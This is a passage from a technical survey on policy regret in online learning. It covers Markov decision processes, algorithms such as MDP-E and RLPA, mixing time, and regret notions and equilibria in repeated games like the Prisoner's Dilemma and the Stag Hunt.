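Kim and colleagues also tested a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, on database questions. On a benchmark of dialogues, where the model's earlier queries stay in its context, the lazy version switched far less often than ordinary Hedge, with little change in estimated loss. Ordinary Hedge did slightly better, but they do not conclude from these data that switching seldom is harmful. On separate questions with no shared history, choosing only among prompts had a lower selection cost than choosing among pairs but led to more failures, because the best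 configurations were not among the prompts. Switching seldom is therefore proven to help in the worst case and helped in the simulations, but these tests do not show that it helps a real model.

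## What if the learner can observe the environment's state?

If the learner can observe the environment's state and knows how actions change it, its policy regret can again be of order $\sqrt T$. A learner that doesn't know how the environment works can also get this rate when it chooses among a few given policies, with a regret bound that does not grow with the number of states.

### Markov decision processes

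The standard model is the Markov decision process. In each round, the learner sees the current state, takes an action and receives a reward that depends on both. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For example, a store manager sees how many items are in stock and decides how many to order. Tomorrow's stock depends on today's stock, the order and random demand.

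The experts here are policies, which give an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A policy's long-run average reward is the value that the learner's average reward per round approaches if it follows the policy forever.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent moves first in each round, so the learner sees the move before choosing its own. The opponent copies the learner's previous move 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. The state is the opponent's current move.

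| Opponent's move (state) | Learner's move | Reward now | Chance that the opponent cooperates next | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 90% | 2.15 |
| cooperates | defects | 5 | 10% | 1.35 |
| defects | cooperates | 0 | 90% | −0.85 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 10% | −2.65 |

The last column assumes a learner that otherwise picks its moves by tossing a fair coin, which earns 2.25 per round on average. The long-run value of a move is the total reward above this average that the learner collects if it makes the move once and then goes back to tossing the coin.

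A learner that weights the moves by immediate reward ends up defecting, because defecting has the higher immediate reward in both states, and it then earns 1.4 per round. A learner that weights them by long-run value ends up cooperating and earns 2.7 per round, the most any policy can earn here. Whatever policy the learner currently follows, cooperating has the higher long-run value in both states, by at least 0.22 when the opponent cooperates and 1.22 when it defects.

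### One copy of Hedge per state

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour turned this idea into an algorithm in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004) and gave the full account in *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009). In their model, the transition probabilities are fixed and the learner knows them, but the rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. After each round, the learner sees what every action would have earned in every state. Regret compares the learner's reward with what the best fixed policy would have earned if followed from the start, so it is a policy regret.

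The learner could run Hedge with one expert per policy, but, as with Exp4, there are usually too many policies to store a weight for each. The MDP-E algorithm instead runs one copy of Hedge in each state, with the actions as its experts.

1. The probabilities of all the copies together form the learner's current policy $\pi_t$.
2. The learner observes the state and draws an action with the probabilities of that state's copy.
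3. It sees the reward function $r_t$ for all states and actions.
4. It computes the long-run value $Q_t(s,a)$ of every action $a$ in every state $s$, assuming that it follows $\pi_t$ afterwards and that the rewards stay as in $r_t$. Each copy of Hedge uses these values as its rewards.

The computation in step 4 is possible because the learner knows the transition probabilities.

The proof uses an identity that connects long-run values to average rewards. Let $\rho(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$, let $d_{\pi'}(s)$ be the share of rounds that policy $\pi'$ spends in state $s$ in the long run, and let $Q_\pi(s,\pi')$ be the long-run value, under $\pi$, of taking the action that $\pi'$ recommends. Then

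$$\rho(\pi')-\rho(\pi)=\sum_s d_{\pi'}(s)\,\bigl[Q_\pi(s,\pi')-Q_\pi(s,\pi)\bigr].$$

For example, if the learner otherwise always defects, cooperating once is worth 1.2 more than defecting when the opponent cooperates and 2.2 more when the opponent defects. If the learner always cooperates, the opponent cooperates in 90% of rounds and defects in 10%. The identity gives $0.9\times1.2+0.1\times2.2=1.3$, which is the difference between the average payoffs of always cooperating (2.7) and always defecting (1.4).

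The shares $d_{\pi'}(s)$ stay the same throughout the game, so the learner's shortfall against $\pi'$, measured in average rewards, is a weighted average of the regrets of the copies of Hedge. This average is at most the largest of those regrets, so the bound does not grow with the number of states.

### Mixing time

The identity concerns long-run averages, but the learner changes its policy in every round and never reaches the long run of any of them. Its current state partly reflects older policies. Even-Dar and colleagues limit this effect with the mixing time $\tau$, which says how fast the process forgets its past. Suppose two learners follow the same policy from different starting points, so that their probabilities of being in each state are $d$ and $d'$. With $P_\pi$ as the matrix of transition probabilities under policy $\pi$, the mixing time is the smallest $\tau$ such that

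$$\lVert dP_\pi-d'P_\pi\rVert_1\le e^{-1/\tau}\,\lVert d-d'\rVert_1$$

for every policy and all $d$ and $d'$. It plays a similar role to flexibility in de Farias and Megiddo's work.

In the example, the learner's move changes the chance that the opponent cooperates in the next round by 0.8, so $e^{-1/\tau}=0.8$ and $\tau\approx4.5$. If the opponent never made mistakes, no finite $\tau$ would exist, because a learner that copied the opponent's moves would never leave its starting state.

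Hedge changes its probabilities by only about $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$. The policies of the last few multiples of $\tau$ rounds are therefore almost the same as the current one, and the lag adds only order $\sqrt T$ to the regret. Neu, György and colleagues, in *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, corrected some errors in the original proof, which had overlooked that long-run values can be negative. Their bound for $K$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1 is

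$$4(\tau+1)+\sqrt{2T(2\tau+3)(2\tau^2+6\tau+5)\ln K}.$$

The number of states affects the regret bound only through $\tau$. Over 10,000 rounds of the example, the bound is about 3,479, or 17,400 on the scale of the game's rewards. Always cooperating earns 27,000, so the learner is guaranteed only 9,600, less than the 14,000 it would get by always defecting. After a million rounds, the guarantee is 2.53 per round, compared with 2.7 for always cooperating.

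Even-Dar and colleagues showed in 2004 that the problem becomes computationally hard if the transition probabilities change over time. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013) still obtains regret of order $\sqrt T$ against a given class of policies if the process mixes uniformly, but its method is efficient only when the class is small enough to evaluate each policy separately. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin et al., 2023) shows that sublinear regret is impossible in general when an adversary chooses the transitions. It gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T+C$, up to logarithms, where $C$ measures how adversarial the transitions are and can be as large as order $T$.

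### When mixing fails or the learner sees less

Chandrasekaran and Tewari (2021), in *Learning in Online MDPs*, compare how the best possible regret grows with $T$ when the transition probabilities are known.

| Process | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No state | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Every policy mixes | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, if every policy keeps visiting every state |
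| Some policy leads from any state to any other | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |

Full information gives the learner more here than it did in environments with a short memory, where the regret rate remained $T^{2/3}$. The learner also sees the rewards in states it is not in, so it can calculate what any policy would have earned from the start. This is the counterfactual feedback described earlier.

Chandrasekaran and Tewari use this for processes with deterministic transitions, where every fixed policy eventually repeats a cycle of states. Their learner treats the cycles as experts and runs a version of Hannan's method that switches only on the order of $\sqrt T$ times. When it switches, it calculates which state it would have reached by then if it had followed the new cycle from the start. It then moves to that state by a path of fixed length and joins the cycle there, so each switch takes a bounded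 number of rounds.

With bandit feedback, the third row is harder because it includes bandits with switching costs. Dekel and colleagues point out that these are Markov decision processes in which the state is the learner's previous choice, so the learner incurs the switching cost whenever it moves to another state.

Chance transitions remove this difficulty if they bring the learner to every state. In the example, even a learner that always cooperates meets a defecting opponent in 10% of rounds. Neu and colleagues use this in MDP-EXP3, which divides each observed reward by the probability of reaching the state and taking the action. The learner calculates the probability of the state from what it knew roughly $\tau\ln T$ rounds earlier, which is 43 rounds in the example with $T=10{,}000$. With more recent information, some states could be out of reach, and the learner might have to divide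 by zero.

If every policy spends at least a share $\beta$ of its rounds in every state, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{\tau^3\,T\,K\ln K\,\ln T/\beta}$$

plus smaller terms. The learner has to know bounds on $\tau$ and $\beta$ to tune the algorithm, and these can be hard to compute.

### Choosing among given policies in an unknown process

In many problems the learner knows neither the transitions nor the rewards, but has a few policies to choose from. For example, a robot may have one walking policy for each type of terrain but be unable to tell which terrain it is on. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) analyses this case for $m$ policies when the transition probabilities and reward distributions are fixed.

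They assume that the best policy has the same long-run average reward from every state, and that this average is at least as high as any other policy's. The best policy must also have a finite span $H$, which is the difference in total reward between starting it in its best state and starting it in its worst. In the example, always cooperating has a span of 3. The other policies can behave badly, for instance by getting stuck.

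The RLPA algorithm works in trials that double in length, starting at 2 rounds. The learner doesn't know $H$, so it uses a guess $\hat H$ that grows with the trial's length, such as the logarithm of that length. Each trial starts with all the policies and repeats the following steps.

1. For each policy, add a margin $c$ to its average reward so far. If the learner has followed the policy for $n$ rounds in $k$ separate episodes, the margin in round $t$ is
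$$c=(\hat H+1)\sqrt{\frac{48\ln(2t/\delta)}{n}}+\hat H\,\frac kn.$$
2. Follow the policy with the highest sum until the total number of rounds spent with it has doubled or the trial ends.
3. If the policy's average drops by more than the margins allow, stop early and discard it until the next trial.

The first term of the margin accounts for chance, and the second accounts for the reward lost by starting each episode in a bad state. Because episodes double in length, the learner needs only about $\log T$ of them per policy, and the second term soon becomes negligible. Step 3 protects the learner from policies with a span above $\hat H$, whose early rewards can be misleading. If $\hat H$ is too small, the learner may discard the best policy too, but the next trial restores it and uses a larger $\hat H$.

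With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{Tm}+m$, up to logarithms. This is much smaller than the $T^{0.89}$ implied by the bounds for EEE, although EEE also covers environments that do not follow a fixed process. The constants are large. With four policies, 95% confidence and $\hat H$ equal to the logarithm of the trial length, the bound falls below $T$ only after about 50 million rounds. It also applies only from round $e^H$, which is round 20 for a span of 3 but round 485 million for a span of 20.

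The number of states does not appear in the bound because the learner estimates only $m$ averages. A learner without a given set of policies must learn what each action does in each state. The best possible regret is then of order $\sqrt{HSKT}$ for $S$ states and $K$ actions, where $H$ is now the span of the optimal policy. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithm that achieves this. With a million states and four actions, $\sqrt{SK}$ is 2,000, while $\sqrt m$ for ten policies is about 3.

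However, RLPA's benchmark is weaker, because its regret does not count any gap between the best of the given policies and the optimal policy.

Azar and colleagues tested RLPA on square grids with four actions, in runs of 100,000 rounds. Each grid had four possible versions, and RLPA received the optimal policy for each. Its regret per round hardly changed as the grid grew, while the regret of UCRL2, a standard algorithm that learns the process from scratch, rose to nearly the maximum possible. A variant of UCRL2 that was given the four versions beat RLPA on small grids but not on large ones. Since the optimal policy was always among the policies RLPA received, the test did not show what happens when all of them are mediocre.

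RLPA uses each reward only for the policy it is following. Crediting every policy that would have taken the same action, as Exp4 does, may speed up learning, but Azar and colleagues warn that it can make the estimates unreliable. A policy that agrees with the learner only occasionally gets its data in very short episodes. The term $\hat H k/n$ then stays large, because almost every round credited to that policy starts a new episode.

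The number of policies can also overstate the difficulty. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) introduces the spanning capacity of a class of policies, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies can together reach at any one step of an episode, in any process with deterministic transitions. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the capacity is at most the number of policies, however many states there are, because each policy reaches one pair per step.

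The capacity can be much smaller than the number of policies. Suppose each policy takes action 1 in one particular state and action 0 everywhere else. With a million states there are a million policies, but if episodes last ten steps, the capacity is only 11. This is because always taking action 0 leads through at most ten states, and a policy behaves differently only if the state where it takes action 1 is one of them.

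### Combining experts state by state

RLPA looks for the best single policy, but different policies may be better in different states. Suppose the opponent in the example copies the learner's previous move only 70% of the time. Always cooperating then earns 2.1 per round, and always defecting earns 2.2. A learner that defects when the opponent cooperates and cooperates when the opponent defects earns 2.5, more than either expert.

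*Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (Mignacco, Jonckheere and Stoltz, 2025) gives a method for learning such combinations. The learner keeps a separate set of weights over the $K$ experts in each state, much as MDP-E does over actions. It updates the weights with each expert's advantage, the extra long-run reward from following that expert for one step and then returning to the current mixture. Future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma<1$ per round. The process is fixed but unknown, so the learner estimates the advantages from experience.

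After $T$ updates, the average value of the learned mixtures falls short of the best state-by-state combination by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2T\ln K}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,T}$$

in expectation, where $\varepsilon$ limits the bias of the estimates. With $\gamma=0.9$, two experts and 200 updates, the second term is 8.3, while the largest possible value is 10. The bound measures the quality of the learned policies, not the reward lost while estimating the advantages.

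Their application is matching items that arrive at random, such as donated organs and patients. A small test had four types of item, queues of at most five, and rewards from 1 to 200 per match. One expert matched the type with the longest queue, one made the most valuable match, and one chose at random. Over 100 runs with three different update rules, the longest-queue expert dominated in 23% to 36% of states, the most-valuable-match expert in 30% to 41%, and the random expert in 29% to 38%. These shares are weak evidence of the experts' strengths, because all three make the same match when only one is possible.

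In a simulated organ exchange with four blood types and three levels of urgency, the learner had three experts and 27 possible actions. It quickly matched the best expert, while learners that chose directly among the actions improved at first and then stalled. With only two experts, one favoring the longest queue and the other the most valuable match, the learner did better than either expert. These results come from ten runs of 200 updates each, and Mignacco and colleagues show the gains only as curves. In the small test, which had about as many experts as actions, combining experts brought little benefit.

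## What happens when the other side has aims of its own?

An opponent that pursues its own rewards can be easier to handle than an arbitrary reactive environment. If both players in a repeated game use algorithms that change their probabilities slowly, such as Hedge or Exp3, both have small external regret and a small amount of a limited form of policy regret. They can still earn little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both learn to defect. Algorithms that try to earn more have to work out how the opponent would respond to a different strategy, and their guarantees need strong assumptions about the opponent.

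### Where small external regret leads

Suppose two players repeat a game, and let $\sigma(a,b)$ be the share of rounds in which player 1 plays $a$ and player 2 plays $b$. These shares form a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player would have earned more by making the same move in every round while the other player's moves stayed as they were. With $u_1$ as player 1's reward, this means for player 1 that

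$$\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,u_1(a,b)\;\ge\;\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,u_1(a',b)\quad\text{for every move } a'.$$

Player 1's external regret per round is the largest amount by which the right-hand side exceeds the left. If both players have sublinear external regret, their per-round regrets go to zero, so their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

In such an equilibrium the players' moves may be coordinated. In Chicken with the rewards given earlier, a player earns 4 for defecting alone, 1 for cooperating alone, 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Two players who take turns cooperating while the other defects earn 2.5 per round on average. If the opponent's moves stayed the same, a player would average 2 by always defecting and 1.5 by always cooperating, so taking turns is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

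In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, because defecting always earns more in that round. Hedge's earlier limit of 294 cooperations in 10,000 rounds also applies here, so two Hedge learners earn at most about 11,200 each on average, compared with 30,000 each if both always cooperated. Neither learner could have prevented this alone, because Hedge learns to defect whatever the other player does. A player that always cooperated with a Hedge learner would earn at most about 440 in total.

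### Two learners that change slowly

In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora and colleagues show that the conflict between external and policy regret disappears if both players use stable algorithms. Stability concerns how much a player's probabilities in a given round would change if the opponent's previous $m$ moves had been different. An algorithm is stable on average if these changes add up to at most $S(T)$ in expectation over the game, where $S(T)$ is sublinear.

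Hedge is stable because its learning rate is of order $1/\sqrt T$, so $m$ different rounds change its probabilities by order $m/\sqrt T$, and the total change over $T$ rounds is of order $m\sqrt T$. Exp3 satisfies the same bound. One observation can change its probabilities a lot if it picked an unlikely option, but it seldom does, so the expected change per round is small. Tit-for-Tat is not stable, because in every round, changing the opponent's last move reverses its next move.

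If both players use stable algorithms with sublinear external regret, both also have sublinear policy regret. The proof compares the learner with a competitor that always plays $a$. Against the moves the opponent actually made, the competitor beats the learner by at most the external regret. The opponent would have reacted to $a$, but stability limits how much its probabilities would have changed, so the reaction adds at most $S(T)$ times a constant that depends on the rewards to that gap.

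This theorem uses a weaker definition of policy regret than before, in which the competitor replaces only the learner's last $m$ moves before each round. The two definitions agree when the opponent has a memory of $m$ rounds, but Hedge remembers every round. The following game shows how much regret the weaker definition can leave out. Each cell gives the learner's reward, then the opponent's.

| | Opponent plays $c$ | Opponent plays $d$ |
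|---|---|---|
| Learner plays $a$ | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Learner plays $b$ | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Playing $b$ always earns the learner 1 more than playing $a$, so a Hedge learner ends up playing $b$, and a Hedge opponent replies with $d$. Over 10,000 rounds the learner earns at most about 11,400. If it had always played $a$, the opponent would have learned to reply with $c$, and the learner would have earned at least 29,800. Its policy regret in the original sense is therefore at least 18,400 and grows in proportion to $T$. With $m=10$, the weaker policy regret is at most about 3,770 and grows only as $\sqrt T$, because ten different moves hardly affect the opponent's Hedge algorithm.

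### Policy equilibrium

Coarse correlated equilibrium assumes that the other player's moves stay the same when one player deviates. Arora and colleagues define an equilibrium without this assumption, as a probability distribution over pairs of reaction rules instead of pairs of moves. With a memory of one round, a reaction rule gives a player's next move for each move the other player could have made in the previous round.

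If the players draw a new pair of rules from the distribution in every round, their moves form a Markov chain. The distribution over rules is a policy equilibrium if the chain has a long-run distribution of moves under which neither player would gain by switching to one fixed move while the other keeps reacting by its rules. If both players have sublinear policy regret, their play approaches the set of policy equilibria.

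Two players who both use Tit-for-Tat and cooperate in every round are in a policy equilibrium, since permanent defection would earn either of them less in the long run. Their play is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because either player would earn more by defecting if the opponent went on cooperating.

Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium. Arora and colleagues show this by constructing stable algorithms that reach any given coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player draws its moves from the equilibrium and checks every $\sqrt T$ rounds whether play has stayed close to it. If not, the player switches to Exp3. With these algorithms, both players have sublinear policy regret, so the equilibrium they reach is a policy equilibrium.

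Mutual defection is therefore a policy equilibrium too, and it is the one that two Hedge learners reach in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Small policy regret allows cooperation but does not ensure it. The theory also covers only two players. With three or more, each player's reaction depends on the others' reactions, and Arora and colleagues do not know how to define policy regret in that case.

### Competitors that react

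Liu and colleagues object that stable opponents hardly respond to recent play, which leaves out much of what makes repeated games interesting. They also object that the competitor repeats a single move, so it can neither react to the opponent nor change during the game.

The second objection matters in Chicken against Tit-for-Tat. Always cooperating earns 2 per round, and always defecting earns 0 in the long run. Alternating averages 2.5 per round, because the learner earns 4 by defecting when the opponent cooperates and then 1 by cooperating when the opponent defects. A learner that always cooperates has almost no policy regret, although it earns half a point less per round than alternating.

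Their alternative is Repeated Policy Regret. Here a strategy gives the probability of every move after every possible history of the game. Let $\pi_t$ be the learner's strategy in round $t$, $\rho_t$ the opponents' strategies, and $J_T$ the learner's expected total loss. Then

$$\text{Repeated Policy Regret}=J_T(\pi_{1:T},\rho_{1:T})-\min_{\hat\pi_{1:T}}J_T(\hat\pi_{1:T},\rho_{1:T}).$$

The opponents' strategies $\rho_t$ are the same in both terms, but their moves differ because the opponents respond to the competitor's moves in the second term. The competitor $\hat\pi$ may respond to the history and change over time.

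In 2005, Martin Zinkevich had proposed a related measure, response regret, which counts a move's effect on the next few rounds as well as on the current one. According to Liu and colleagues, minimising it is a convex problem, but the learner has to store a strategy for whole histories of play. With two moves per player, about a million histories are possible after ten rounds. Repeated Policy Regret avoids this by limiting memory, but its loss then contains products of the learner's probabilities in successive rounds. This makes the problem non-convex, so a learner that improves its strategy in small steps can get stuck.

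### What the opponent and the competitor must not do

No learner can keep Repeated Policy Regret sublinear without restrictions on both sides. Liu and colleagues prove that three are necessary.

| Restriction | On the competitor | On the opponents |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy changes little in total over the game | necessary | not necessary |
| The strategy cannot distinguish perfectly between all histories | necessary | necessary |

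Two of the proofs use a game in which the learner guesses one side of a coin each round and loses 1 for each wrong guess. The opponent always shows the side that the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner loses at least $T/2$ on average over $T$ rounds. A competitor that may change its strategy in every round can guess right every time. So can a competitor that uses one unchanging strategy but remembers everything, because it can count the rounds and choose its guess based on the round number.

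A variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator earns 4 shows why the opponents' memory has to be restricted. The opponent has two extra moves and plays one of them in round 1. In round 2 it copies the learner's first move if it played one extra move, and does the opposite if it played the other. From round 3 onwards it repeats its own last move. If it knows the learner's strategy, it can choose its extra move so that, with probability at least 1/2, it defects for the rest of the game. The learner then earns at most 2.5 per round on average. A competitor that makes the right first move gets cooperation for the rest of the game and earns at least 3 per round, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000 or more.

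Liu and colleagues formalize the restriction on memory as the exponentially decaying memory described earlier, in which a parameter $\gamma<1$ limits how much earlier rounds can affect a player's probabilities.

### Three algorithms

Liu and colleagues give three algorithms that use only a window of recent rounds. This adds an error per round that shrinks exponentially with the length of the window. In the table, $P$ limits the total change in the competitor's strategy, and $\Delta$ limits the total change in the competitor's and the opponents' strategies. The bounds omit the window error, constants and logarithms.

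| Algorithm | Regret it bounds | Bound | Main extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed leader with restarts | Repeated Policy Regret | $T^{0.8}P^{0.2}$ | a subroutine that solves non-convex problems |
| Gradient steps | local version | $\sqrt{TP}$ | none |
| Long-run frequencies | Repeated Policy Regret | $T^{3/4}\Delta^{1/4}$ | opponents change their strategies slowly |

**Perturbed leader with restarts** applies Hannan's method, follow-the-leader with random disturbances, to whole strategies. The learner restarts every $(T/P)^{0.4}$ rounds so it can follow a changing competitor. With $T=10{,}000$ rounds and $P=1$, it restarts about every 40 rounds.

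Gradient steps minimise a simpler quantity, Local Repeated Policy Regret. The competitor replaces the learner's strategy in only one round, and the regret adds up the resulting changes in total loss. The loss is linear in a change to a single round, so the learner can improve its strategy by small steps. The idea comes from the game theory principle that if no player can gain by deviating once, after any history, then no player can gain by a longer deviation.

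**Long-run frequencies** treats the last few rounds as the state of a Markov decision process with several players. The learner chooses how often each combination of state and moves should occur, because the average loss is linear in these frequencies. The frequencies also depend on the opponents' strategies, which the learner sees only after it has chosen, so the algorithm penalises frequencies that do not fit those strategies.

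The objection that the opponents hardly react also applies to the bounds for the perturbed leader and for gradient steps. With two players, these bounds require $\gamma\le1/8$, so the probability of any move can differ by a factor of at most 8/7 between any two histories. An opponent's probability of cooperating can therefore vary by at most 1/15, for example from 7/15 after the worst history to 8/15 after the best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual rewards, the learner never comes out ahead by cooperating against such an opponent. Cooperating once loses the learner at least 1 point immediately and changes fewer than 0.1 of the opponent's later moves on average, gaining at most 4 points from each.

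The long-run frequencies method allows stronger reactions. It requires every player to make each move with some minimum probability after every history. An opponent that copies the learner's last move 90% of the time meets this condition. But for that opponent and a memory of one round, the bound contains a constant of about $3\times10^{31}$, so it guarantees nothing in a game of practical length.

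### Experiments with the Stag Hunt

Liu and colleagues tested gradient steps in a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. Each earns 1 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. Both players used the algorithm for 100,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.01 and a memory of one, two or three rounds. Each of the 10,000 runs began with a random initial strategy.

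Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so with probability above 2/3. Two players without memory who start at random and gradually shift towards the choice that currently earns more would both end up hunting stag in only 2 out of 9 cases, with an average reward of about 0.61. Liu and colleagues conclude that minimising local regret leads players to hunt stag together more often, but they report average rewards only as curves. The experiment is an easy test of cooperation, because hunting stag together is an equilibrium even if the game is played once. It does not show that the algorithm would lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means giving up an immediate gain.

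They also connect Repeated Policy Regret to subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain by deviating after any history, including histories that normal play never produces. If all players have small regret over a stretch of rounds and repeat that stretch forever, their play is close to such an equilibrium when only slowly changing deviations are considered. A separate algorithm computes an approximate version in which the players may coordinate their moves. Its error after $T$ iterations is of order $T^{-2/7}$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many iterations.

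### What the learner has to know about the opponent

All three algorithms use the opponents' complete strategies, including the probability of every move after histories that never occurred, which is far more than the full-information setting provides.

According to Liu and colleagues, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk proved in 2012 that a learner without access to the opponent's full strategy cannot in general achieve small regret in repeated games. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) similarly conclude that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee that a learner and its partner will learn to cooperate, even if the learner knows that the partner's strategy is cooperative in a reasonable sense. The assumptions behind de Farias and Megiddo's methods would be enough, but Loftin and Oliehoek consider them too restrictive for many realistic settings.

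### An opponent that responds by a fixed rule

A learner does not need to know the opponent's full strategy if the opponent responds according to a fixed rule that the learner can learn from experience. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* proves this for games in which both players' moves change a hidden state and each player sees only signals of it. An example is a security system defending a network against attackers who probe its defences and adapt.

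The game consists of $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The learner chooses a policy for each episode, and the opponent's strategy in that episode depends, by a fixed rule, on the learner's last $m$ policies, including the current one. Policy regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy, given the response the opponent settles into when the learner keeps playing that policy. In the game above with moves $a$ and $b$, if such an opponent usually replied to $a$ with $c$, then $a$ would be the better policy, and the learner would have to discover this to keep its regret small.

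Two further assumptions make the rule learnable. The learner's signals over a few steps must reveal enough about the hidden state, and the opponent's response must change smoothly with the learner's policy, as seen from the opponent's side. An opponent that always picks its best reply violates the second assumption, because a tiny change in the learner's policy can make it switch moves. An opponent that picks better replies with higher probability can satisfy it.

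The algorithm proceeds in epochs.

1. Find all models of the game and of the opponent's rule that fit the data so far reasonably well. Among these models and all policies, pick the combination that promises the highest reward.
2. Follow that policy for $m-1$ episodes and discard the data, so that the opponent's response can settle.
3. Keep following the policy and record the data, for at most 2 episodes in the first epoch, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on.
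4. End the epoch early if the new data contradict the chosen model.

Without step 4, a policy that looks good only because the learner knows little about it could run for a constant fraction of the game. At most 14 epochs can reach their full length over 10,000 episodes, and the bound also limits how many end early.

Policy regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the game. This is better than the $T^{2/3}$ that a learner with bandit feedback can guarantee against environments with a short memory, because those environments may change their losses from round to round. The opponent here follows a fixed rule, so old data remain useful and the learner seldom has to change its policy. A similar guarantee holds if the opponent remembers every policy but gives older ones geometrically less weight.

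The rate is also the best possible. The lower bound uses a game with visible states and an opponent that always makes the same move. The learner then only has to find the best of several actions, which is an ordinary bandit problem, and regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable even there.
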